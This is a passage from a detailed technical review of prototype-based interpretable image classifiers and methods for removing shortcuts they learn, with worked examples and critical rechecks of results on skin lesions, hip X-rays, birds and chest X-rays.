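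None of this guarantees that PIP-Net's pictures show the parts of the image its prototypes respond to, because PIP-Net uses the same kind of convolutional backbone as ProtoPNet and creates its pictures by the same enlargement method.

### Coloured patches on skin images

The skin images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection with a well-known flaw. Half of the photographs of benign lesions contain round or oval coloured patches used for colour calibration, and none of those of malignant lesions do. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 16,998 benign and 2,192 malignant images without correcting this flaw.

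To find the artifact prototypes, they used existing masks of the coloured patches in each image. They flagged a prototype if at least 20 per cent of the places where its activation was above 0.1 overlapped with a coloured patch. This gave 43 artifact prototypes.

The paper gives the total number of prototypes as 119 in its results table and a footnote, but as 113 in the text, which reports that disabling the flagged ones left 75. That is a reduction of 38, although 43 were flagged. Perhaps the other five had negligible weight, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. These inconsistencies don't affect the accuracies.

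To test whether the network relied on the coloured patches, Nauta and colleagues used malignant images into which an earlier study had pasted such patches. The table shows the percentage of images that PIP-Net classified correctly before and after they disabled the flagged prototypes.

| Test images | Original network | After disabling artifact prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no coloured patch | 67.0 | 69.3 |
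| Malignant, coloured patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, no coloured patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Benign, with coloured patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| All original test images | 94.1 | 93.5 |

(The paper lists the accuracy on malignant images as "specificity" and that on benign images as "sensitivity", which is the reverse of medical usage.)

The original network relied heavily on the shortcut. Pasting in a patch made it call most malignant lesions benign and lowered its accuracy by 57.9 points. After the prototypes were disabled, the same patches lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, from 69.3 to 65.7 per cent. Nauta and colleagues compare the 65.7 with the original network's 67.0 instead of the edited network's 69.3, which makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is. Still, disabling the prototypes removed about 94 per cent of the loss in accuracy, without any retraining.

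In one of their example images, a malignant lesion with a coloured patch pasted on, the original network scored "benign" at 271.7 and "malignant" at 48.1. Disabling the artifact prototypes reduced the benign score to 0.2 and left the malignant score unchanged, so the evidence of malignancy the network had already detected was enough to make the prediction correct.

The edit made the network much safer but lowered its overall test score from 94.1 to 93.5 per cent, so anyone who judged the edit by ordinary test accuracy would have rejected it.

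### The gap that remains

Of the 361 malignant test images, the edited network classified about 250 correctly without the pasted patches and 237 with them. The difference of 13 images could mean that some of the remaining prototypes still respond to coloured patches. Alternatively, a pasted patch may cover part of the lesion and hide evidence of malignancy, which would lower accuracy even in a network that ignored coloured patches. Pasting in patches of plain skin of the same size and shape would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control and tests only one trained network.

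The coloured patches may still have had some influence after the edit. The network was right on 99.9 per cent of benign images with a patch and 93.8 per cent of those without, a difference of 6.1 points, compared with 4.4 points before the edit. Remaining influence from the patches could explain this difference, but the two groups contain different photographs, and the lesions in the first may simply be easier to recognise as benign. Digitally erasing the patches from the benign images and testing them again would show whether the patches still affect the network's predictions.

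On benign images with a coloured patch, the network found an average of 13.6 relevant prototypes before the edit and 2.6 after it, so about eleven prototypes per image had been responding to the patch or to something that overlapped with it. PIP-Net had used dozens of prototypes to represent the artifact, even though its training pushes each cell towards one prototype. The edit worked because the masks allowed Nauta and colleagues to find these prototypes together. With an average of 2.6 left, some images may have had no evidence, and the paper doesn't specify how Nauta and colleagues counted an image with two scores of zero.

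### How much the masks contributed

Few hospitals will have a mask for every artifact in their images. Nauta and colleagues reply in the footnote that a person could collect the artifact prototypes by hand, since there are only 119 prototypes to check. That is plausible for prototypes that nearly always match a coloured patch, as ten in their published pictures clearly do, but less plausible for borderline cases. Under the 20 per cent rule, a prototype qualifies even if four fifths of its matches are elsewhere, so its ten best matches might not include a coloured patch. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes that have no clear concept.

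The low threshold probably made the removal more thorough, but it also removed other evidence. Disabling a prototype that responds only to coloured patches would change nothing on images without one. Yet accuracy on those images rose by 2.3 points for malignant lesions and fell by 1.8 for benign ones. At least some of the disabled prototypes must therefore have responded to other things, and they had counted as evidence that a lesion was benign. A stricter threshold would have kept more of that evidence but might have left more of the shortcut in place. The paper reports results for only one threshold.

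The masks also depend on the prototypes' locations being right. The rule could miss a prototype that responded to a colour chart from a neighbouring cell, outside the mask. The accuracy on the pasted images doesn't depend on these locations.

### What refitting might bring back

Nauta and colleagues did not refit the last layer after disabling the prototypes, so their experiment shows that the coloured patches have little influence through the remaining prototypes at their existing weights. Refitting might still amplify a weak response to the patches, as seems to have happened with the yellow square on the stop signs.

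Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting as future work that might improve accuracy. They cite research showing that ordinary networks can benefit from refitting on a small set of images without the misleading correlation. Such a set would be easy to assemble here by leaving out the benign images with coloured patches. Nobody appears to have published a refit of PIP-Net on these images, with or without the patched ones.

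### A hip X-ray that gives away the answer

The hip X-rays come from Ziekenhuisgroep Twente, a Dutch hospital group, and nobody had planted or marked a shortcut in them. PIP-Net classified 94.0 per cent of the test images correctly. Nauta and colleagues found that 20 of its 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to one type of view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room for patients who can't move, and some of the images show the edge of the bed. These patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view alone is a good predictor.

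Earlier work had given reason to suspect such a shortcut. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reported that networks trained on 17,587 radiographs could predict five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures, as well as fractures. The networks identified the scanner model almost perfectly. But they were trained to predict each variable, whereas people noticed the emergency-room view simply by reading PIP-Net's prototype explanations.

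Nauta and colleagues disabled all 20 prototypes. The scores of both classes then fell to zero for roughly half of the images with that view. The network had no other evidence for a fracture in those images, and it abstained.

This is a strong result as a test of the explanation. Faithfulness of score already implies that removing all the evidence for a class leaves a score of zero, but the experiment shows how often the view-specific prototypes were the only evidence. For any of these patients, a doctor would originally have seen a confident "fracture" prediction with no support from prototypes that also work on standard views.

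It is much less satisfactory as a repair. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but the patients affected are those who can't move and most need a diagnosis. The paper doesn't report what happened to the other half of the images. Some genuine evidence for a fracture may have remained in them. If only evidence against one remained, the network would predict "no fracture" instead of abstaining, possibly for a patient it had previously classified correctly.

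It is also unclear whether all 20 prototypes were shortcuts. A hip looks different from another angle, so a prototype for a real sign of fracture in the emergency-room view might well respond only to that view. In the same paper, Nauta and colleagues consider two prototypes for healthy ankles medically sensible, although one appears only in images taken from the front and the other responds to the same joint seen from the side. One could check the hip prototypes by comparing their activations on emergency-room images with and without a fracture. If they respond equally to both, they detect the view. The paper reports neither this comparison nor the edited hip network's accuracy.

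A coloured patch is easier to test than an X-ray's viewing angle because someone can paste a patch into an image without changing the lesion. Nobody can add or remove a viewing angle this way. The closest substitute would be images of the same patient from several angles, which hospitals usually take.

The remaining prototypes may contain other shortcuts. The one with the largest weight for "fracture" is on the hip joint, but the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues think this prototype may be detecting arthritis or bone loss, which are associated with age and make a fracture more plausible without showing one. Maurice van Keulen, a co-author, describes a similar case in the University of Twente's *Developing AI that doctors can trust*, where a fracture model relied on wrinkled skin because more than 90 per cent of the X-rays of elderly people showed fractures. Doctors also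 take age into account, so whether to disable an age-related prototype is partly a medical decision.

For some artifacts, changing the data is better. In the ankle X-rays, one prototype responded to casts and splints, which appear only after someone has diagnosed a fracture. Images with casts or splints should not have been in the collection, and Nauta and colleagues recommend using the prototype to find and remove them.

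### Later tests of PIP-Net

Studies since 2023 have again disabled prototypes, but apparently none has repeated the test with pasted patches. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted the network to three-dimensional brain scans and trained five versions to detect Alzheimer's disease. Two radiologists judged the 35 prototypes, and De Santi and colleagues disabled those that didn't show a pattern consistent with their class. Balanced accuracy stayed at 82 per cent on average. But the radiologists had found about 90 per cent of the prototypes coherent, so there was little to disable. The scans contained no known shortcut, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. The result shows that removing a few questionable prototypes did no measurable harm, but it doesn't show that removing them corrected anything.

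Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ran a more direct test in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. They trained PIP-Net on two datasets in which the background predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In MetaShift, cats and dogs differ in how often they appear indoors or outdoors. Six computer science students reviewed the prototypes and marked those that didn't focus on the animal. The researchers had told them about shortcuts, so the study tested removal by informed users without masks.

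The table shows accuracy in per cent, both on average and for the worst group, the combination of animal and background on which the network is least accurate. The original figures are averages over three training runs, and the others are averages over six editing sessions.

| Network | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
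| Original | 92.3 | 71.9 | 80.9 | 52.4 |
| Prototypes disabled | 92.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| Disabled, then ordinary retraining | 92.4 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 53.3 |
| Disabled, then CBDebug | 93.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 |

Disabling the marked prototypes raised the worst group's accuracy by about 2.5 points in both collections. The standard deviations are also between 2 and 3 points, so this small gain is uncertain. On Waterbirds, the gap between the worst group and the average narrowed only from 20.4 to 18.2 points. Disagreement about what to remove is unlikely to be the main reason the gain was small, since pairs of users who edited the same Waterbirds network agreed on 97.9 per cent of their judgements.

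Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removing prototypes may not be enough. The remaining prototypes may still carry some information about the background, and the network may have learned too little about the animals to replace what it lost. The second problem resembles the one with the hip X-rays, where half of the affected images had no other evidence. Both problems can occur together, and accuracy for the worst group doesn't distinguish between them.

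Ordinary retraining after the removal did slightly worse than removal alone. Enouen and Galhotra take this as a sign that the network had relearned to use the background, because doing so still helped it classify the training images. The differences are within the spread between sessions, so the evidence for this is not firm. The retraining adjusted the backbone as well as the last layer, so the network could have learned new background prototypes rather than only reweighting old ones.

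Their own method, CBDebug, uses the disabled prototypes to find the training images that can correct the network. It first records how strongly those prototypes respond to each image. It then makes a second copy of these records with the labels shuffled, which breaks the link between background and animal, and trains a small classifier to tell the two versions apart. If the classifier estimates a probability η that an image's record comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets this weight:

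weight = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird in front of water fits the original pattern, so η might be 0.3 and the weight 0.43. A waterbird in front of land looks more like a shuffled record, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. CBDebug also pastes pieces of background from the disabled prototypes into low-weight images, keeps the images' labels, and then retrains the whole network.

This raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds to 79.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Using a prototype that faithfully detects the background as a guide to the training data was evidently more useful than deleting it. On MetaShift, the worst group reached only 57.3 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between cats and dogs.

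## Birds and chest X-rays: retraining with human corrections

CBDebug changes how much each training image counts. Other methods change the training objective by penalizing the network for using anything a person has marked as irrelevant. The penalty can move the prototypes and, in some methods, change the backbone, so the network may learn something better in place of the shortcut, which pruning doesn't allow.

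### Masks drawn by a radiologist

Researchers at Duke University used this idea to build *IAIA-BL* (2021), a ProtoPNet for mammograms. The network first classifies the edge of a breast lesion as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated (with thin spikes), then uses the three scores to estimate whether the lesion is malignant. An ordinary ProtoPNet had reached high validation accuracy, but its heatmaps highlighted medically irrelevant regions.

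A radiologist therefore marked the relevant parts of the edge on 30 images. The other training images had only a rectangle around the lesion. The researchers turned these marks into a fine-annotation loss:

loss = sum over marked images of (sum over prototypes of the image's class of ‖m · heatmap‖ + sum over all other prototypes of ‖similarity map‖)

Here m is 0 for the pixels marked as relevant and 1 for all others, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a prototype responds at just two points, with a similarity of 4 on the lesion's edge and 3 on a label in the corner. If the image belongs to the prototype's class, the mask removes the first point and the penalty is 3. If the image belongs to another class, the prototype shouldn't respond anywhere, and the penalty is √(16 + 9) = 5. Training adds this loss to ProtoPNet's usual ones and adjusts the backbone and the prototypes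 together. For images marked only with a rectangle, the penalty applies to everything outside it.

To check the result, the researchers introduced activation precision, the share of a heatmap's most strongly highlighted five per cent of pixels that lies in the relevant region. The paper reports that the radiologist's marks improved both performance and explanations. But the loss and the measure both rely on the enlarged heatmap, so neither would detect a corner label that influenced the prediction through a cell on the lesion's edge. The test set also had only 78 images, which came from the same health system as the training images.

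### Forbidden and protected patches

A mask applies only to the image it is drawn on. Bontempelli and colleagues wanted corrections that carry over to other images. In their method, ProtoPDebug, a person judges prototypes, so one judgement about a blue square applies to every image that contains one. They released a first version in May 2022 and the final one at ICLR in 2023.

For each prototype, the person sees heatmaps of the training images that activate it most. If a highlighted region looks like a confound, ProtoPDebug cuts it out, passes the cut-out through the backbone and stores the result as a forbidden patch, for one class or for all. The person can also mark good regions as patches to remember. After the person has reviewed all the prototypes, the network trains further with two extra losses, and the process repeats until the person finds no more confounds.

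The first extra loss is the forgetting loss:

L_for = (1/v) · Σ_y max act(p, f)

In this formula, v is the number of classes, p runs over the prototypes of class y, f runs over the patches forbidden for that class, and act is the usual activation. The loss takes the strongest response of any prototype in each class to any patch forbidden for that class, and averages these maxima over the classes. Suppose a class has two prototypes and one forbidden patch, a blue square, to which they respond with 6.8 and 1.2. The class contributes 6.8, so training first pushes the first prototype away from the square. Once that response drops below 1.2, training starts pushing the second prototype away, even if nobody flagged it.

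The remembering loss does the reverse for the protected patches g:

L_rem = −(1/v) · Σ_y min act(p, g)

The formula picks out the weakest response of any prototype of the class to any protected patch, and because of its minus sign, training strengthens that response. Taken literally, this has an odd side effect when a person protects both a beak and a wing. The weakest response may well be that of the beak prototype to the wing, and training would then make that prototype respond more strongly to wings.

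ProtoPDebug minimises the ordinary ProtoPNet loss plus λ_f · L_for + λ_r · L_rem, where λ_f and λ_r set the strength of the forgetting and remembering corrections. For the birds, λ_f was 100 and λ_r was 0, so forgetting was the only correction used.

This objective can in principle change the whole network, but in their experiments Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pretrained layers of the backbone to direct the corrections at the prototypes. They don't say whether the two small layers that ProtoPNet adds after the backbone remained trainable. They also switched off projection because it tended to draw the prototypes back towards the confounds. Without projection, a prototype was no longer identical to a patch from a training image, so its picture could show only the nearest matches.

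### Coloured squares on birds

For the first test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and added a coloured square at a random position in the training photographs of three, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. They gave ProtoPDebug one forbidden patch per colour. For comparison, they trained a plain ProtoPNet on the same training photographs, another on photographs without squares, and several networks with the *IAIA-BL* penalty and pixel masks for some or all of the photographs.

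They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of photographs labelled as a species that really show it) and recall (the share of that species' photographs that the network labels correctly).

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a network labels 25 photographs as albatrosses and 20 of them are, its precision is 0.8. If there are 40 albatrosses in total, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For several species, the researchers averaged the scores across species.

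With three corrections, ProtoPDebug matched the network trained on clean photographs. Three pixel masks gave no improvement over a plain ProtoPNet. Adding masks to more photographs helped, but even with masks on all of them, the results did not match ProtoPDebug's.

The comparison with pixel masks may be a little unfair to the Duke method, which was designed to adjust the backbone but was tested with it frozen. On the other hand, Bontempelli and colleagues chose the strength of the method's penalty by its F1 on the test set, which should have favoured it.

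The success of ProtoPDebug is more informative. Like the stop signs that all had a yellow square, the three affected species had no clean training photographs, yet the network learned to recognise the birds. But the experiment differs from the stop-sign case in two important ways. The corrections were in place from the start of training, so the experiment shows that the forgetting loss can prevent a shortcut, not that it can remove one the network has already learned. The pretrained layers were also frozen, so training could not reshape most of the backbone around the squares, whereas it could have done so with the stop signs.

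The experiment also covers only half of what a repair requires, because none of the test photographs contains a square. Bontempelli and colleagues illustrate their method with an albatross photograph that a network misclassifies because it contains another species' square, but they report no scores for such photographs. A network could recognise birds well without squares and still change its answer when one appears.

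They did consider pruning. In one network, both prototypes of an affected species had learned the square, so deleting them would have left that species with none. They then added a loss that pushes prototypes of the same class apart. One prototype still learned the square, and the other responded to something that would have been of little use for classification. They show these cases as pictures and don't report accuracies for them. Still, the first case shows directly that two prototypes can learn the same planted artifact, and such duplication might also explain part of the stop-sign result.

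### Natural backgrounds, and confounds that replace each other

The second test used confounds that nobody had planted. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted test birds onto other species' backgrounds to find species for which the background mattered. They compared a ProtoPNet trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds alone, and kept the 20 species with the largest difference between the two. They then repeated the comparison among these 20 and corrected the five most affected.

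In the final version, the corrections came from laypeople recruited online, with a new group of ten for each round. They only had to decide whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or just background. This took about six seconds per image, and they agreed 96 per cent of the time. A patch counted as a confound if at least eight of the ten called it background.

The two versions of the paper give the same scores for the plain ProtoPNet but different ones for ProtoPDebug. The table shows F1 for each species and the averages.

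| | Plain ProtoPNet | ProtoPDebug, first version | ProtoPDebug, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| **Mean F1** | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| **Mean activation precision** | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

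(The plain network's ten listed precision values actually average 0.72, so the final improvement in activation precision is about 18 points, not the 22 that the paper reports.)

The gain in F1 is probably real, since the mean rose in both versions, but its size is uncertain. The flycatcher gained 0.02 in one version and 0.26 in the other, while the sparrow gained 0.09 and 0.01 in the same two versions. The test set averages fewer than 30 photographs per species, and the table gives no error ranges. The five species were also the most extreme of 200, and extreme cases tend to look less extreme when remeasured.

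During the corrections, new confounds replaced old ones. At first, the prototypes learned branches for two species and the sky for a third. After people forbade these, the network mostly avoided them, but an albatross prototype now responded to the sea. In Bontempelli and colleagues' first version, a cliff swallow prototype moved from tree branches to a chain.

This happens because the forgetting loss covers only the patches on its list, while the classification loss still rewards any feature that predicts the species. If albatrosses usually appear at sea, the sea is the next most useful feature once the first confound is forbidden. Even in the test with squares, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned the water, which was not on the list.

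Background patches became rarer with each round. People labelled 19 of 97 patches as background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. The loop then stopped with those three still in place, because it accepts a prototype once the image that most activates it shows no confound.

People also can't forbid a replacement shortcut they can't see. After several rounds, the network might settle on one that heatmaps don't reveal, such as the compression traces described earlier. Reviewers would approve the highlighted patches, and the correction loop would end with the shortcut in place. CBDebug partly avoids the problem of one background replacing another, because its weighting also makes related background features less useful, including ones nobody has listed.

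### Chest X-rays from other collections

In the third and hardest test, Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network to distinguish chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from X-rays showing no disease. Earlier research had found that a network trained on these images relied heavily on confounds from the way the images were taken or annotated. One of the two training collections dates from 2017, before COVID-19, so all 250 positive images must have come from the other. Any feature that distinguishes the two collections would therefore help predict the label. The 1,744 test images came from two further collections.

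Lab members made the corrections. They aren't radiologists, so they flagged only obvious confounds, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, and both numbers also appear in the final version of the paper.

The corrected network still performs poorly, although its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. A network that called every image positive would have a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 1 for the positive class, giving an F1 of 0.51. Its F1 for the negative class would be zero, so its average would be 0.26, the same as the plain ProtoPNet's score. The paper doesn't specify whether the X-ray scores are averages over both classes, as in the bird experiments, but it does mention that the plain network predicted COVID-19 too often, which would fit an average. Tossing a coin would give an average of about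 0.49. On either reading, the corrected network's 0.54 is only slightly better than the score of a rule that ignores the image.

The plain network leaned towards "positive" even though only about three per cent of its training images were positive. This may be because the unfamiliar X-rays resembled the positive collection in some irrelevant way.

When Bontempelli and colleagues repeated the last two rounds without the remembering loss, the final F1 was 0.40, so about half of the improvement depended on it. They explain that a network has trouble finding and keeping good prototypes by itself when confounds are everywhere. F1 reached 0.55 in the third round and didn't improve in the fourth. Perhaps the remaining confounds lay inside the lungs, where the researchers hadn't tried to judge what was relevant.

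### Confounds without a visible prototype

ProtoPDebug assumes that a confound acts only through prototypes that recognise it. But a person can correct only what the pictures show, and the yellow square on the stop signs still had an influence after pruning.

The forgetting loss deals with part of this difficulty because it compares every prototype of the class with the forbidden patch, including prototypes whose pictures look harmless. If the stop-sign network had several spare copies of a prototype for the square, one correction would act on all of them.

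ProtoPDebug would do less about entanglement. Suppose a prototype for the lettering has an activation of 3 on an ordinary stop sign and 5 when a square sits below the letters. Its activation on a cut-out of the square alone might be only 0.4. The forgetting loss would then count the 0.4 and miss the 2 that the square adds on a sign. The backbone also processes the cut-out without its surroundings, so the resulting vector may not match the one that the same square produces on a sign. Applying ProtoPDebug to the stop signs and recording each activation with and without the square would show how much of the square's influence remains.

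The method also suffers from the inaccuracy of the standard heatmaps, which determine both what the person sees and what gets cut out. If a prototype responds to a wing but its heatmap highlights the sky, people will forbid a piece of sky that the prototype hardly responds to, and the correction will do very little. The rise in activation precision can't reveal such mistakes, since it depends on the same heatmaps. The rise in F1 is better evidence that many of the corrections changed what the prototypes respond to.

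### Learning from ratings

With ProtoPDebug, a person has to inspect the prototypes again after every round. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) introduces R3, a method that trains a second network to evaluate the prototypes instead.

Online workers rated heatmaps on bird photographs from 1 to 5, with six workers for each. They first judged how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and could then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted part was. From 500 averaged ratings, Li and colleagues formed about 49,000 pairs and trained a reward model to predict which heatmap in a pair people preferred. The model gives each heatmap a reward r between 0 and 1, and training treats the probability that people prefer heatmap a to heatmap b as

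e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The model picked the preferred heatmap in 90 per cent of pairs from ratings it had not seen. With only 100 ratings, this fell to 70 per cent.

R3 then changes the prototypes in two ways. Prototypes with a fairly low average reward move towards better patches, by maximising

Σ r / (100 · d² + 1)

over the training images of the class, where d² is the squared distance from the prototype to its nearest patch in the image. If the heatmap on an image has a reward of 0.8, that image contributes 0.4 at a squared distance of 0.01 and the full 0.8 at zero. An image with a reward of 0.1 can never contribute more than 0.1, so there is little to gain from staying close to it.

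This produces only small shifts. The nearest patches to a background prototype are also background, so all its rewards are low and there is no better patch nearby to move it to. R3 therefore replaces the worst prototypes, drawing random patches from the class's images until one has a high enough average reward. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it replaced 365 of 2,000 prototypes and adjusted 749.

Finally, the whole network trains again with ProtoPNet's ordinary losses so that the backbone and last layer adapt to the new prototypes. The table shows accuracy and activation precision, in per cent, for three of the backbones with ten prototypes per class.

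| Backbone | Measure | Original | After changing prototypes | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Accuracy | 77.58 | 50.41 | 79.60 |
| | Activation precision | 63.12 | 82.72 | 81.62 |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 78.52 | 56.36 | 80.25 |
| | Activation precision | 71.45 | 83.69 | 83.52 |
| DenseNet-161 | Accuracy | 79.75 | 62.75 | 79.48 |
| | Activation precision | 82.56 | 87.55 | 87.60 |

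Changing the prototypes without retraining lowered the networks' accuracy by 17 to 27 points. Retraining restored it, and with most backbones raised it one or two points above the original. The heatmaps stayed on the birds. The same procedure also slightly raised the accuracy of two newer prototype networks. It did the same on photographs of cars, after Li and colleagues trained a new reward model for them.

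Li and colleagues attribute the small gains in accuracy to the removal of shortcuts, but the gains could have other causes. Their test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. They also report no test with swapped backgrounds or planted artifacts, and no comparison with a ProtoPNet that simply trained for longer.

The reward model has learned to give low rewards to heatmaps that miss the bird. A prototype that moved from the sky to the sea would therefore get a low reward, whereas a list of forbidden patches would catch it only if someone had added the sea. However, the final retraining includes no penalty. That did little harm on these birds, where the background helps modestly at most. If every photograph of a species had a coloured square, the ordinary losses would encourage the network to learn the square again.

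The rating scale also determines what R3 can correct. A prototype that responds to compression traces on a wing would get a high rating, because its heatmap lies on the bird. Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters could also make the opposite mistake, training a network to stop using features such as texture or contrast that look confusing to people but help distinguish species.

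## Choosing another model that avoids a prototype

Proto-RSet computes a set of last layers that fit the training data about equally well, and the user picks one that gives the unwanted prototype a weight of zero. The corrections described so far instead change a single trained network. Jon Donnelly, Hayden McTavish and colleagues, most of them from Rudin's university, introduced Proto-RSet in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025.

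### Many models that fit equally well

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that "there is often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same error rate (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit.

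Models with similar accuracy can rely on quite different evidence. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used seven kinds of model to predict whether people would default on a loan. Logistic regression was right 73.1 per cent of the time and a two-layer additive model 73.8 per cent. When the researchers scrambled the figures for how much of their available credit people were using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23 per cent, but the additive model's didn't change.

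One of the equally good models might not rely on the shortcut, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to get rid of it. But Rudin and colleagues point out that treating good models as interchangeable assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so we can't tell from the loss which models will fail on data from a different source.

### An ellipsoid of last layers

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is generally intractable. Donnelly and colleagues therefore keep the backbone and prototypes fixed and vary only the last layer. Fitting that layer is a convex problem, so gradient descent can find the best weights w\*, with loss L\*. Their Rashomon set contains all weights w whose training loss is at most θ, which is usually 1.1 times L\*.

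Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic:

loss(w) ≈ L\* + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, singly or together. Requiring the loss to be at most θ gives the inequality

(w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) / (2(θ − L\*)) ≤ 1

This describes an ellipse centred on w\* when there are two weights, and an ellipsoid when there are more. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, had developed the approach for simpler models of tabular data.

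Donnelly and colleagues keep the Hessian H small by allowing each prototype a weight only for its own class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, an unrestricted last layer has 400,000 weights, and its Hessian would take up 640 gigabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes, apparently by counting bits as bytes.) With the restriction, the layer has 2,000 weights and its Hessian takes up 16 megabytes.

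Suppose a stop-sign class has one prototype for a sticker and one for the lettering, and the loss is lowest when their weights are 2 and 3. That lowest loss is 0.50, so the limit θ is 0.55 and the loss may rise by 0.05. The diagonal entries of H are 0.04 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.03. Changing the sticker's weight by a and the lettering's weight by b therefore raises the loss by 0.02a² + 0.03ab + 0.02b².

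| Sticker weight | Lettering weight | Rise in loss | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 3 | 0.080 | no |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.035 | yes |

Setting the sticker's weight to zero without changing the lettering's weight takes the model out of the set. Raising the lettering's weight to 4.5 brings it back in. Forbidding the sticker prototype cuts the ellipse along the line where the sticker's weight is zero, and the part of that line inside the ellipse covers lettering weights between about 3.63 and 5.37. In higher dimensions, a flat cut through an ellipsoid leaves a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove further prototypes in the same way.

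Sometimes no model in the set avoids the prototype. If the sticker prototype's best weight had been 3, removing it would have raised the loss by at least 0.079. That exceeds the set's limit, so Proto-RSet would report that every model in the set uses that prototype.

The entry for the pair determines how much weight moves from one prototype to the other. For two prototypes of the same class, it depends on the product of their activations in each training image, so it is large when both tend to activate in the same images, even if their patches look different. If the entry were zero here, raising the lettering prototype's weight wouldn't help, and removing the sticker prototype would raise the loss by the full 0.08. If it were 0.04, as for two exact copies, the copy would take over the entire weight and the loss wouldn't rise. A prototype is therefore easiest to remove when another can replace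 its contribution, which is a problem if that contribution comes from detecting the sticker.

### Removing prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Computing the set from a trained ProtoPNet took less than 20 minutes in every case. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes one at a time, stopping early if no more could be removed. Each removal took a few seconds at most, and test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

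They compared this with four other methods. Naive removal sets a prototype's weights to zero and changes nothing else. A second version then retrains the last layer with a penalty on the removed prototypes' weights. Hard removal keeps those weights at exactly zero and refits all the others. The fourth method is ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network to avoid patches that people have forbidden.

Naive removal lowered accuracy substantially. The paper contradicts itself about which of the other methods kept up with Proto-RSet in accuracy. In the text it is only hard removal, but in a caption it is only naive removal with retraining. Both refit the last layer, so it wouldn't be surprising if both did well. They differ in whether the removal lasts, because naive removal with retraining, which uses a penalty, gave some weight back to the removed prototypes, and gave back more as more prototypes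 were removed.

Hard removal is the more revealing comparison because, like Proto-RSet, it guarantees a weight of zero, and it finds the last layer with the lowest training loss under that condition. Proto-RSet is faster, offers a choice among several acceptable models and warns when a removal would harm the model too much. The experiment does not directly test shortcuts, because it removed prototypes at random.

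### Thirty-one people and a biased bird model

For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues created a shortcut by adding a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth as wide and as high as the picture and was placed at random. They didn't alter the photographs of the other 100 species. Of the networks they trained on these photographs, they chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, because the gap suggested that it relied on the squares.

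The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who completed the task, either for finding no more than two of the 27 clearest artifact prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square. The results therefore describe the remaining 31 people, who did the task reasonably well.

The remaining 31 users removed 80.8 prototypes each on average, three times as many as the researchers' own list contained. The paper calls all of these prototypes confounded, which probably overstates the number, because the rejection rule didn't cover users who removed a prototype that showed a bird's wing but came from a photograph with a square in it. The number removed also varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

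The researchers then applied every method except hard removal to the prototypes that each user had chosen. The table gives the average computing time and the average change in validation accuracy, with standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Naive removal | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
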